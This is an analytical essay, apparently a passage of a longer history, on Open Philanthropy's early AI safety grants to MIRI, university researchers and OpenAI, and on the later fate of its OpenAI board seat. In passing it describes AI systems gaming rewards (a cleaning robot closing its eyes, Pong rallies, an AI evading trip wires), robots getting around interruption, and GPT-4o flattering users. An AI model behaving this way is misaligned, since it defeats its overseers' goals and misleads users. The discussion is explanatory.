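The most important was a very positive review of logical induction, which no outsider had reviewed in 2016. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was rated outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria equally well and was as excited about MIRI's research.

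This was close to what Dewey had said was missing, an expert who had examined the work and thought highly of it. The advisors were still sceptical on balance, so the review is good evidence that an outsider who disagreed with them could affect a decision. But the outsider needed an advisor's good opinion to have that much influence. A logician with no standing in machine learning would not have met the conditions, even if well qualified to judge the mathematics. In 2016 the outside reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper had called it an important milestone, but MIRI did not get the larger grant.

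Open Philanthropy also did not state how many people it asked, and one glowing review after a long search is weaker evidence than one from the first person asked. If ten researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of being enthusiastic about a mediocre result, the chance that at least one will be is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

The other reason, which was unrelated to whether HRAD works, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement of its approach.

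Open Philanthropy concluded that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It did not say that the chance had risen, and Dewey's 10 percent was arguably nontrivial already. The review seems to have made Open Philanthropy more comfortable with a bet that it could have justified earlier under its stated philosophy.

### What became of HRAD

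Logical induction helped MIRI win the grant, but MIRI was free to spend the money on other work. According to its strategy update (MIRI 2024), its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering. By December 2020, Soares thought this effort had "largely failed". MIRI continued HRAD only on a smaller scale, so the years covered by the grant were not a straightforward test of it.

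In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. Their practical conclusion resembles that of the advisors, who had told Open Philanthropy that the agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. But a lack of time does not show that the research was wrong or addressed the wrong problem.

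MIRI now prioritizes policy and communications, and wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its output in 2026 includes policy memos and AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, according to its updates page.

People close to the research still disagree about its value. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee speaking personally called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Responding to Ngo, a researcher who had found the main result behind one of the field's papers said he loved the work as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection with aligning the AI that companies are developing now.

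Dewey was right to take seriously the possibility that advanced AI would grow out of existing methods. Ngo, although critical of Christiano's strategy, wrote in the next post of his series that AI had come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. It is less clear that the alternative to HRAD has worked. One participant in the discussion of Ngo's first post thought that events had resoundingly vindicated Amodei and Christiano's outlook and that technical safety research had become surprisingly good. Ngo found this bizarre, given recent incidents of AI systems hacking on their own.

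HRAD never reached maturity, so nobody can check Dewey's 10 percent estimate against the outcome. Ngo is trying to use the theory to align neural networks that developers have built without understanding them, a use he thinks both MIRI and Christiano overlooked. To do this, he will need to connect the theory to modern AI systems, which Dewey expected to be extremely difficult.

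## The advisors' own research agenda and the grants that followed

In June 2016, three months before Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI's mathematics, its technical advisors Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt published their own research agenda with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine-learning system could cause harm by accident and suggested experiments on them.

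Karnofsky (2016) disclosed his ties to the four advisors in a blog post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund.

The paper was not independent support for the funder's priorities. A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had listed many of the same problems, such as systems that seize control of their own reward signal or fail when their surroundings change. Open Philanthropy was working with its advisors to identify the most important technical challenges. It began with "close contacts" and planned to consult more widely later. Amodei and colleagues thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey for helpful discussions.

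### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful, unexpected results. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The stated goal leaves out other things people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route |
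| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the stated goal | The robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real goal is too expensive to do often | The robot must tell a lost phone from a sweet wrapper without asking about every object |
| Safe exploration | Trial and error is itself dangerous | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
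| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those in its training | The robot has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap |

The discussion of side effects is typical of how they worked. A designer can't list in advance everything a robot shouldn't damage, so might penalise change in general. The robot would lose reward in proportion to how much the room differed from its starting state. But such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This fails too if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may be the most destructive choice. They proposed first testing whether a system could learn to leave obstacles alone without an explicit instruction, using a simulated room full of obstacles that were rearranged for every trial.

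Amodei and colleagues' examples of reward hacking included the radio circuit that MIRI had cited in support of its theoretical work. The two groups agreed more about the danger than about how to address it. Amodei and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that researchers should build simulated worlds where cheating is possible and look for learning methods that resist it.

Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without imagining a superintelligent machine, and that such scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and little concerned with modern machine learning. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise wanted to ground the worries in "real machine learning research". A doctoral student could now work on alignment with ordinary tools and publish in the usual venues,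 regardless of their supervisor's view of Bostrom's arguments.

Researchers taking this approach might solve the office version of a problem without helping with the systems that worried Open Philanthropy most. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that all five problems would matter more as AI improved. This is most convincing for reward hacking, since a more capable system can find more ways to cheat. It can also defeat some of the remedies. The paper suggested deliberately leaving a weakness in the system as a trip wire and watching whether the AI exploited it, but conceded that a sufficiently capable AI might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

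### Learning from human judgments

The paper's section on scalable oversight drew heavily on an essay by Christiano. A person could judge how well a robot had cleaned an office by inspecting it for hours, but training might require many thousands of such judgments. Christiano proposed collecting a few careful judgments and letting the system learn which easier-to-obtain signals predict them. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches the result of a full inspection, and later that the amount of visible dirt usually predicts the answer. Sweeping dirt under the rug would break that relationship, so a well-trained robot should avoid it.

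This was part of a larger idea that Christiano called "act-based agents". An act-based agent chooses its actions according to what its overseer would want it to do, instead of pursuing a distant goal of its own. Dewey based much of his alternative to HRAD on this approach.

A year after the agenda appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried out learning from human judgments on simulated robots and Atari games. Three of the six authors, including Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, said that Open Philanthropy was not funding the collaboration or directly involved in it, although it had by then given money to OpenAI. The method was a loop:

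1. A neural network controls the robot or plays the game.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. They can also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices.
4. The first network learns by trial and error to earn as much predicted reward as possible, which produces new behaviour for the person to compare.

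If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip a chance of about 73 percent, and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the odds that one beats the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because they make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

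| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the task's true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but often worse than training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The robot landed upright and repeated the flip |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The robot learned to do it |
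| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Successful much of the time, but changing backgrounds confused the system |

People judged less than 1 percent of the systems' behaviour. The backflip was the most important result, because it was unclear how to write a formula that rewarded one, while a person can easily recognise one. Teaching it took less than an hour of human time. In the racing game Enduro, the system trained on human feedback did better than one standard learning method that had access to the real score. Players score by passing other cars, which a beginner rarely manages by luck, but people also gave credit for getting closer to passing. In Q*bert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

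The evidence was weaker than the table suggests. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks, but the researchers made them for all three new behaviours and two of the robotics tasks.

One failure was a small case of reward hacking. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The reward predictor had captured only part of the goal. Asking for new comparisons throughout training fixed the problem, but this works only if the person making the comparisons can see what is wrong.

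By 2025, training on human preferences was a standard stage in making chat assistants, though developers had added other sources of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that year that it had trained its R1 model by automatically checking its answers to mathematics and coding problems, and had used a learned model of human preferences to reward helpfulness and harmlessness. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company attributed the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had quickly approved of responses they would not have wanted after thinking about them, a problem Christiano had hoped to solve with occasional careful judgments.

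### Where the money went

Between 2016 and 2018 Open Philanthropy made at least seven sizeable awards for technical research at universities, worth about $13.2 million together.

| Awarded | Recipients | Amount | Fit with the five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell and colleagues, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Partial: learning human values |
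| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years | Close: robustness, and systems that know what they don't know |
| July 2017 | Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, Montreal | $2,400,000 over four years | Left open |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 over four years | Very close: reward hacking and oversight |
| May 2018 | Seven doctoral fellows | About $1,245,000 over five years | Close for two of the seven |
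| July 2018 | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Related: security against attackers |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 over three years | Partial: robustness and interpretability |

Levine and Dragan's grant matches the advisors' agenda most closely. *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety* proposed looking for reward hacking in real robots. One possible test was to ask a robot to deliver a container of liquid when emptying it first would make the job easier but defeat its purpose. Levine and Dragan also planned to physically stop robots in the middle of a task and see whether the robots learned to get around the interruption. A section of the proposal explained how the work met the funder's priorities, so those priorities affected at least how they presented it. However, Dragan had already published on side effects and on whether a robot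 would let people switch it off before she received the grant.

Russell's centre received 42 percent of the money, mainly because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks. It also understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. In 2000, long before the advisors had an agenda, he had co-written a paper on inferring goals from behaviour. The centre's possible topics also included the properties of ideal value systems, which is closer to philosophy than to anything in the 2016 paper. The advisors still had a part in measuring the centre's success. Open Philanthropy gave a 50 percent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the relevant advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

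Two advisors reviewed Liang's proposal, and both recommended the grant, although they disagreed with him and with each other about parts of the proposal. Open Philanthropy left these disagreements unresolved instead of setting a fixed research plan. It also recorded that Liang, an outside academic, had once persuaded Dewey, the program officer, that a line of research Dewey had doubted was likely to be useful.

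Bengio led one of the best deep learning groups in any university. According to Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), some advisors had reservations about his plans. Open Philanthropy still gave him the full $400,000 a year he said he could use, and expected the grant to be worthwhile even if he did exactly what he had proposed. But renewal would depend partly on the advisors' assessment, and was unlikely if Bengio spent half or more of the money on directions Open Philanthropy found unpromising. These terms gave him freedom for four years, but also a reason to move towards the advisors' views before the renewal decision.

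Open Philanthropy selected fellows based more on the applicant than on the research topic. According to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it chose the seven from more than 180 applicants for their ability and their interest in AI's long-term effects. Aditi Raghunathan worked on making systems provably reliable against attackers, and Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn safely, in research the 2016 paper had cited. Ruth Fong worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which was outside the five problems but was a speciality of Olah's. The others included Noam Brown, who had built a program that beat top professionals at poker, and Jon Gauthier, who studied how people learn language.

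Fellows could choose their own research topics, but Open Philanthropy offered suggestions from its advisors and other researchers. A later version of the fellowship page grouped many of these suggestions under reward learning, reliability and interpretability. Open Philanthropy warned on the page that its reading list probably overrepresented deep learning and authors its staff had talked to.

The 2017 grant to MIRI fit the advisors' agenda least, yet it was worth more per year than the grant to Russell's centre, which averaged $1.11 million a year. Groups therefore did not have to follow the advisors' agenda to get funding, even when the advisors doubted their main research. An advisor later benefited directly. In December 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2019), Berkeley received $1,111,000 for research led by Steinhardt, on subjects including robustness and value learning.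 His expertise was an obvious reason to fund him, and he had also helped define what the funder considered good safety research.

### Would deep learning have done it anyway?

One explanation for the agenda's success is that a small network made it respectable, first through a paper from prestigious laboratories and then through grants to prestigious professors. A rival explanation is that deep learning began to work and people began to rely on it, so researchers would have studied its failures regardless of who funded them.

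The rival account is strongest for distributional shift and safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged a sizeable literature on both but found less on side effects and reward hacking. Public money for related work soon followed. In November 2018, Photonics Media (2018) reported a $10 million grant from the US National Science Foundation for a centre on the security of machine learning. According to the UVA Security Research Group's *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Boneh and Liang both belonged to the centre. Both already had money from Open Philanthropy. But Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led the centre, several other universities took part, and a $100,000 gift to Boneh does little to explain a public grant of that size. The grant shows that the government would pay for research on attacks against AI systems, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone would have paid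 for work on side effects.

Christiano and colleagues said that their work on learning from human preferences followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and his co-authors, who had published on it in 2012 and 2014, and they cited many other precursors. Earlier researchers had used much simpler tasks. Deep learning made the larger experiment possible, and someone else would probably have tried it before long. Christiano and his colleagues, who tried it first at that scale, were worried about misaligned AI. That may have made them more willing than others to spend time on a method whose first results, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip, had little immediate practical use.

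The timing also weakens the case that grants caused the paper's early success. Within weeks of its release, MIRI told its readers that Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had all showcased the paper and that Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review had covered it. MIRI also called the agenda "very promising". All this came before any of the university grants in the table. Open Philanthropy had provided some earlier help by contributing to the Future of Life Institute's competition, which supported Christiano's work on the paper. But the names of Google and OpenAI probably helped the paper's reception more than that of a little-known grantmaker.

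Personal contact seems to have persuaded Bengio to take AI safety seriously. One commenter in a forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, recalled that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another gave much of the credit to Bengio's student David Krueger, who ran meetings on AI safety at MILA. These are second-hand recollections, but neither commenter thought the grant had persuaded him. Krueger had also given detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Bengio may have had a link to the network through his student before he received funding from it.

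The list was still in use in 2024. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) called it a commonly cited taxonomy and compared three of its problems with real cases to find what such frameworks miss. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presented it beside a newer list of four "unsolved problems", which added monitoring AI systems and the safety of their wider surroundings. Schulman and Steinhardt, who had co-written the first list, were two of the newer list's four authors, so the overlap between the lists is weak evidence that outsiders had arrived at the same priorities.

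The network probably led to earlier work on side effects, reward hacking and oversight, and made less difference to work on robustness. All of this work depended on deep learning's success, since the advisors had designed their agenda around it.

Open Philanthropy could get better evidence by comparing its fellows with the applicants who narrowly missed selection. If both groups later worked on safety at the same rate, the fellowships had little effect on what people studied. Seven fellows are too few for a firm answer, but the programme later added ten in 2020, four in 2021 and eleven in 2022. The comparison would measure the effect of the funding but not of the paper, because the unsuccessful applicants could read the paper too.

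To test the paper's influence, someone could count publications on each of its five problems before and after June 2016, and do the same for failures of deep learning that the advisors left off their list. If research on both grew equally fast, the list probably mattered little. Someone could also ask the first reward hacking researchers with no ties to the network how they learned of the problem. Some would have read about it in the 2016 paper, and others would have seen it in their own systems.

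## The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's largest early grant on AI went to OpenAI, where two of its technical advisors worked. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was still a nonprofit and could spend the money as it liked. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money alone.

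OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research wherever there was promising work, and for careful study of the policy problems that advanced AI might bring. He also wanted OpenAI to do good basic research, and Open Philanthropy hoped to put the lab in closer touch with groups such as FHI.

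### The published case

Open Philanthropy's argument went roughly as follows:

1. Transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, and work on its risks would matter most if it did.
2. In that case, the organisations building the most advanced AI would probably have far more influence than those that only tried to reduce the risks.
3. OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted the description. Both were outside universities and government, worked explicitly towards transformative AI, advanced the state of the art and employed top researchers.
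4. A funder closely involved with such an organisation could increase the amount of safety work done there. It could also make the subject more respectable elsewhere, learn about the field and get to know leading researchers.
5. OpenAI was an especially good partner because its leaders shared Open Philanthropy's values but started from different assumptions. It was also in San Francisco, and some people at the two organisations already knew each other.

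Open Philanthropy based the third step largely on the views of its technical advisors. (A third company, Vicarious, might also have qualified, but it published too little for the staff to tell.) Amodei had also contributed to the first step through the 2016 forecast. He and Christiano worked at OpenAI, and they may well have joined because they thought it would matter. Their opinion could therefore be sincere and well informed, but people who had chosen to work there would be expected to hold it. Their view has held up well, since OpenAI became one of the world's most important AI developers.

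The fourth step is weaker, because an organisation can be very important and still hard for an outside director to influence. Open Philanthropy gave no example of a funder that had changed a research laboratory in this way, and it did not explain what Karnofsky could do if OpenAI's leaders disagreed with him.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI had already disagreed once, about how widely to share AI. When OpenAI started, its founders stressed the importance of distributing it widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published material closer to the second view, and Open Philanthropy's staff no longer knew of any clear disagreement, though they expected that some might arise.

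Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years. Its first question was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. That is a fair standard for judging the grant because Open Philanthropy chose it in advance.

### Why $30 million

OpenAI's grant was twenty times as large per year as MIRI's 2016 grant. Some people online put the ratio at sixty to one by comparing OpenAI's three-year total with MIRI's single year.

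| Grant | Total | Per year | OpenAI's yearly sum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 20 |
| Russell's centre at Berkeley, 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.11 million | 9 |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | $1.25 million | 8 |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30,000,000 over three years | $10 million | 1 |

Open Philanthropy expected the grant's size to surprise people and thought it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate all its reasoning, but it did give some reasons. It was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, and it thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came early. It also found planning more than ten years ahead very hard. A close relationship with a leading laboratory would help it respond to many possible situations, whereas a particular line of research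 might suit only one. OpenAI also had other large sources of money, so Open Philanthropy would not be funding too much of its budget.

Most of these reasons explain why Open Philanthropy wanted the partnership, but not the size of the grant. If a seat on the board was the main benefit, Open Philanthropy should have paid the least that OpenAI would accept. It did not describe any negotiation over the amount or say whether $10 million in total would have been enough.

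The grant was small compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but large compared with what OpenAI was spending. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. Its total expenses were therefore around $32 million, and $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of them.

### The disclosures and the process

Open Philanthropy ended its announcement with a relationship disclosure. Amodei and Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

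Before recommending the grant, Open Philanthropy's staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders. They also consulted the technical advisors and other organisations, including AI laboratories and groups working on safety. Someone other than the grant's investigator wrote the public explanation, and the investigator and OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

The announcement did not name the investigator, although Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) named Beckstead as the investigator for MIRI's second grant. The OpenAI announcement also did not mention any recusal by Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano. One of them may have stepped back without being mentioned. But Open Philanthropy had a recent precedent for keeping a colleague with a conflict of interest out of a grant decision, since Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director,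 had taken no part in the 2016 decision on MIRI.

### The conflict of interest

Karnofsky was normally one of the people who approved Open Philanthropy's grants. This grant gave him a seat on OpenAI's board and sent money to the employer of two of his housemates, Christiano and his future brother-in-law, Amodei. Both men were advising Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's importance while OpenAI was paying them.

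None of this shows that anyone acted in bad faith, and few funders would have disclosed so much. In a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked whether the arrangement had turned out to be suspicious. A critic replied that a funder should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders don't have to work out how suspicious each decision is. The critic's argument is the better one, because outsiders could not see the internal memo and so could not tell a sound judgment from a favour.

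Karnofsky could have recused himself from part of the decision. Only he could say whether he wanted the seat, but Tuna could have decided on the money without him. Open Philanthropy could also have relied on Steinhardt and Olah to assess OpenAI's importance. Olah worked at Google, which owned DeepMind, so his job might have biased him, but towards DeepMind rather than OpenAI.

The conflict continued after Open Philanthropy made the grant. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so Karnofsky's duties on the board included overseeing the work of someone he had been living with when he took the seat. He would have heard about problems early, but found it awkward to be severe about them. Because oversight was a large part of what Open Philanthropy hoped to gain from the grant, this seems at least as serious as the conflict over the money.

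### The lack of outside review

For its much smaller 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy had consulted outside academics and published several of their reviews. It named no outside reviewers for the OpenAI grant and published no outside reviews. Its staff did talk to people at other laboratories and safety organisations, some of whom may have objected, but Open Philanthropy did not report their views or whether the plan changed after these conversations.

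Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether one outside director could influence a young laboratory run by its founders, so mathematicians and computer scientists would not have been the right reviewers anyway. People who had served on technology company boards, or lawyers who advised nonprofit boards, would have had relevant experience without needing an opinion on when transformative AI would arrive. They might have asked what would happen to the seat once the money ran out, and what the board could actually do if it lost confidence in the chief executive.

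The advisors were qualified to judge whether OpenAI's research was among the best in the world, and their judgment was probably right. But it did not settle the separate question of whether the seat was worth having.

### Credibility and speed

Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) raised another objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 percent of OpenAI's pledged funds. Hoffman argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, most likely Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

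He was thinking of someone who came to the subject a year later and wanted to know where to give money. That person would see that Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI as part of its safety work, that it also funded the other safety organisations, such as MIRI, and that those organisations had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems. They might conclude that everyone who worried about AI approved of OpenAI.

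Several people answered Hoffman in the comments. One, a friend of someone with ties to both organisations, saw no sign that OpenAI needed legitimacy, since it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Another could not think of anyone who had started to trust OpenAI because of the grant. A third pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received, so $30 million might matter a good deal to OpenAI.

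OpenAI's spending in 2017 supports that last reply and weakens Hoffman's claim that the price was trivial. But he also objected to the grant if the money did matter, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous. Open Philanthropy could not easily respond that the $30 million was only the price of the partnership, because it had written that it would expect general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership.

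Later events made the worry about speed more concrete. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that many early members of OpenAI's safety group came from effective altruism, though it does not discuss the grant. Hao adds that much of what later made OpenAI successful began as safety projects. Her examples include scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew out of the method that Christiano and his colleagues had tested by teaching a simulated robot to do backflips.

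If Hao is right, the people may have sped up OpenAI more than the money did. One of the grant's defenders on the Effective Altruism Forum thought so too. They considered the grant quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat made OpenAI easier to influence. But they also estimated that employees with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and they thought the grant was not responsible for most of those employees being there.

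It may still have been responsible for a few. Suppose these employees brought advanced AI forward by 18 months, and the grant's implicit endorsement accounted for 5 percent of that. The world would then have lost about four weeks of preparation. The 5 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, but the example shows why the grant's defenders need to say what the seat achieved. If it achieved little, it would not justify losing even four weeks.

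### Karnofsky's defence and other replies

Karnofsky defended the grant in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress in AI is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare, but did not think this was the only consideration. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and guessed that it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable" and treated the grant as a separate question, because much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

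He was right to separate the two. A director can improve an organisation that does harm overall, and a board seat may be worth more at a dangerous company than at a harmless one. But his comparison with an imaginary replacement is impossible to check, and he did not name a decision that his presence on the board had changed.

Someone writing as one of the funders gave a more detailed defence in an online discussion, after reviewing communications from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky about them. This person saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. They thought it more likely that OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or that its first donors would have given more. They hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed things down. They remembered that Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was friendly and relaxed,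 and would have liked Open Philanthropy to join but did not need it to.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the grant made OpenAI possible. But if Altman wanted Open Philanthropy to join and could manage without its money, it is unclear why the seat cost $30 million.

Another participant objected that OpenAI's later success had not been certain. They compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an outstanding result. With money for 100 draws, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Another $30 million raises it to 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73 percent. The figures are illustrative, and investors may well have been willing to pay for smaller successes along the way. Still, a grant can make a success more likely even if the organisation would have survived without it.

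Public accounts of what Karnofsky did on OpenAI's board are vague. The writer who had spoken to him recalled that he had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another commenter remembered an Open Philanthropy employee mentioning positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Boards often have to keep their discussions private, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nothing changed. But without examples, outsiders can't answer the first question Open Philanthropy had set for itself.

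One optimist thought the grant had succeeded when OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. A sceptic replied that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had at that time, and that the amount used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 311 times as much by 2027 (4.2^4), and the promised amount would be less than 0.1 percent of it. Karnofsky had also left the board almost two years before the announcement, so it is hard to attribute the promise to his seat.

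### The seat after Karnofsky

Karnofsky stayed on the board for more than a year after the three-year grant ended. He left in 2021, citing a possible conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start the rival company Anthropic.

According to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky invited Toner to replace him on OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, citing her expertise in AI policy and her role as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She had also worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, which had funded the creation of the Georgetown centre. Toner was well qualified, but if Karnofsky chose her, he passed the seat to someone he already knew when the board could have used a director from outside his circle. The published terms promised him a seat by name and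 did not mention a successor, so Open Philanthropy probably had no formal right to fill it.

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Four votes was the smallest possible majority, so the removal would have failed if someone loyal to Altman had held Toner's seat. The vote is the clearest sign that the seat Open Philanthropy paid for in 2017 gave its holder real power.

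Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She accused him of repeated dishonesty in a longer interview that Hetzner (2024) described the following May.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, at their request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He thought D'Angelo had probably asked for it, and he knew only vaguely of Toner's past at Open Philanthropy. His testimony is good evidence against the theory that effective altruists on the board planned the removal by themselves.

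Sutskever also thought the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced in board matters. He had gotten much of his own evidence from Mira Murati, another OpenAI executive, without checking it with the other people involved.

The case reached a jury in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley were among the witnesses. According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed. Jurors had reason to bear in mind that she had fallen out with the company's leaders. But if she was right, the board seat no longer provided what Open Philanthropy had wanted in 2017, when it expected a director who would come in every week and know the organisation well enough to respond to whatever happened.

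Altman returned within five days, after most of the company had turned against the board. Toner resigned, which ended Open Philanthropy's connection with the seat. One defender of the grant argued that this result makes the seat look worse than it was, because traders on prediction markets had at first thought it plausible that Altman would stay away. That is a fair warning against judging by the outcome alone, but a board that can dismiss a chief executive and can't keep him out has less power than its formal rules suggest. Open Philanthropy had not discussed this possibility when it explained the grant.

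During those five days the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and thought Toner had been the director most supportive of the idea. He did not know which side had first approached the other, and the talks ended almost immediately. Toner testified at the trial that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive, which she called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto 2026).

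At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked in turn about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy's link to Karnofsky, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and her work with her brother at Anthropic. The links were real, but they don't show that Toner was acting for Anthropic. A board that feared its company was about to collapse had good reason to call a competitor with similar technology and a strong interest in safety. A director with no connection to these people could have made the same suggestion, and the lawyer would have had no such links to ask about.

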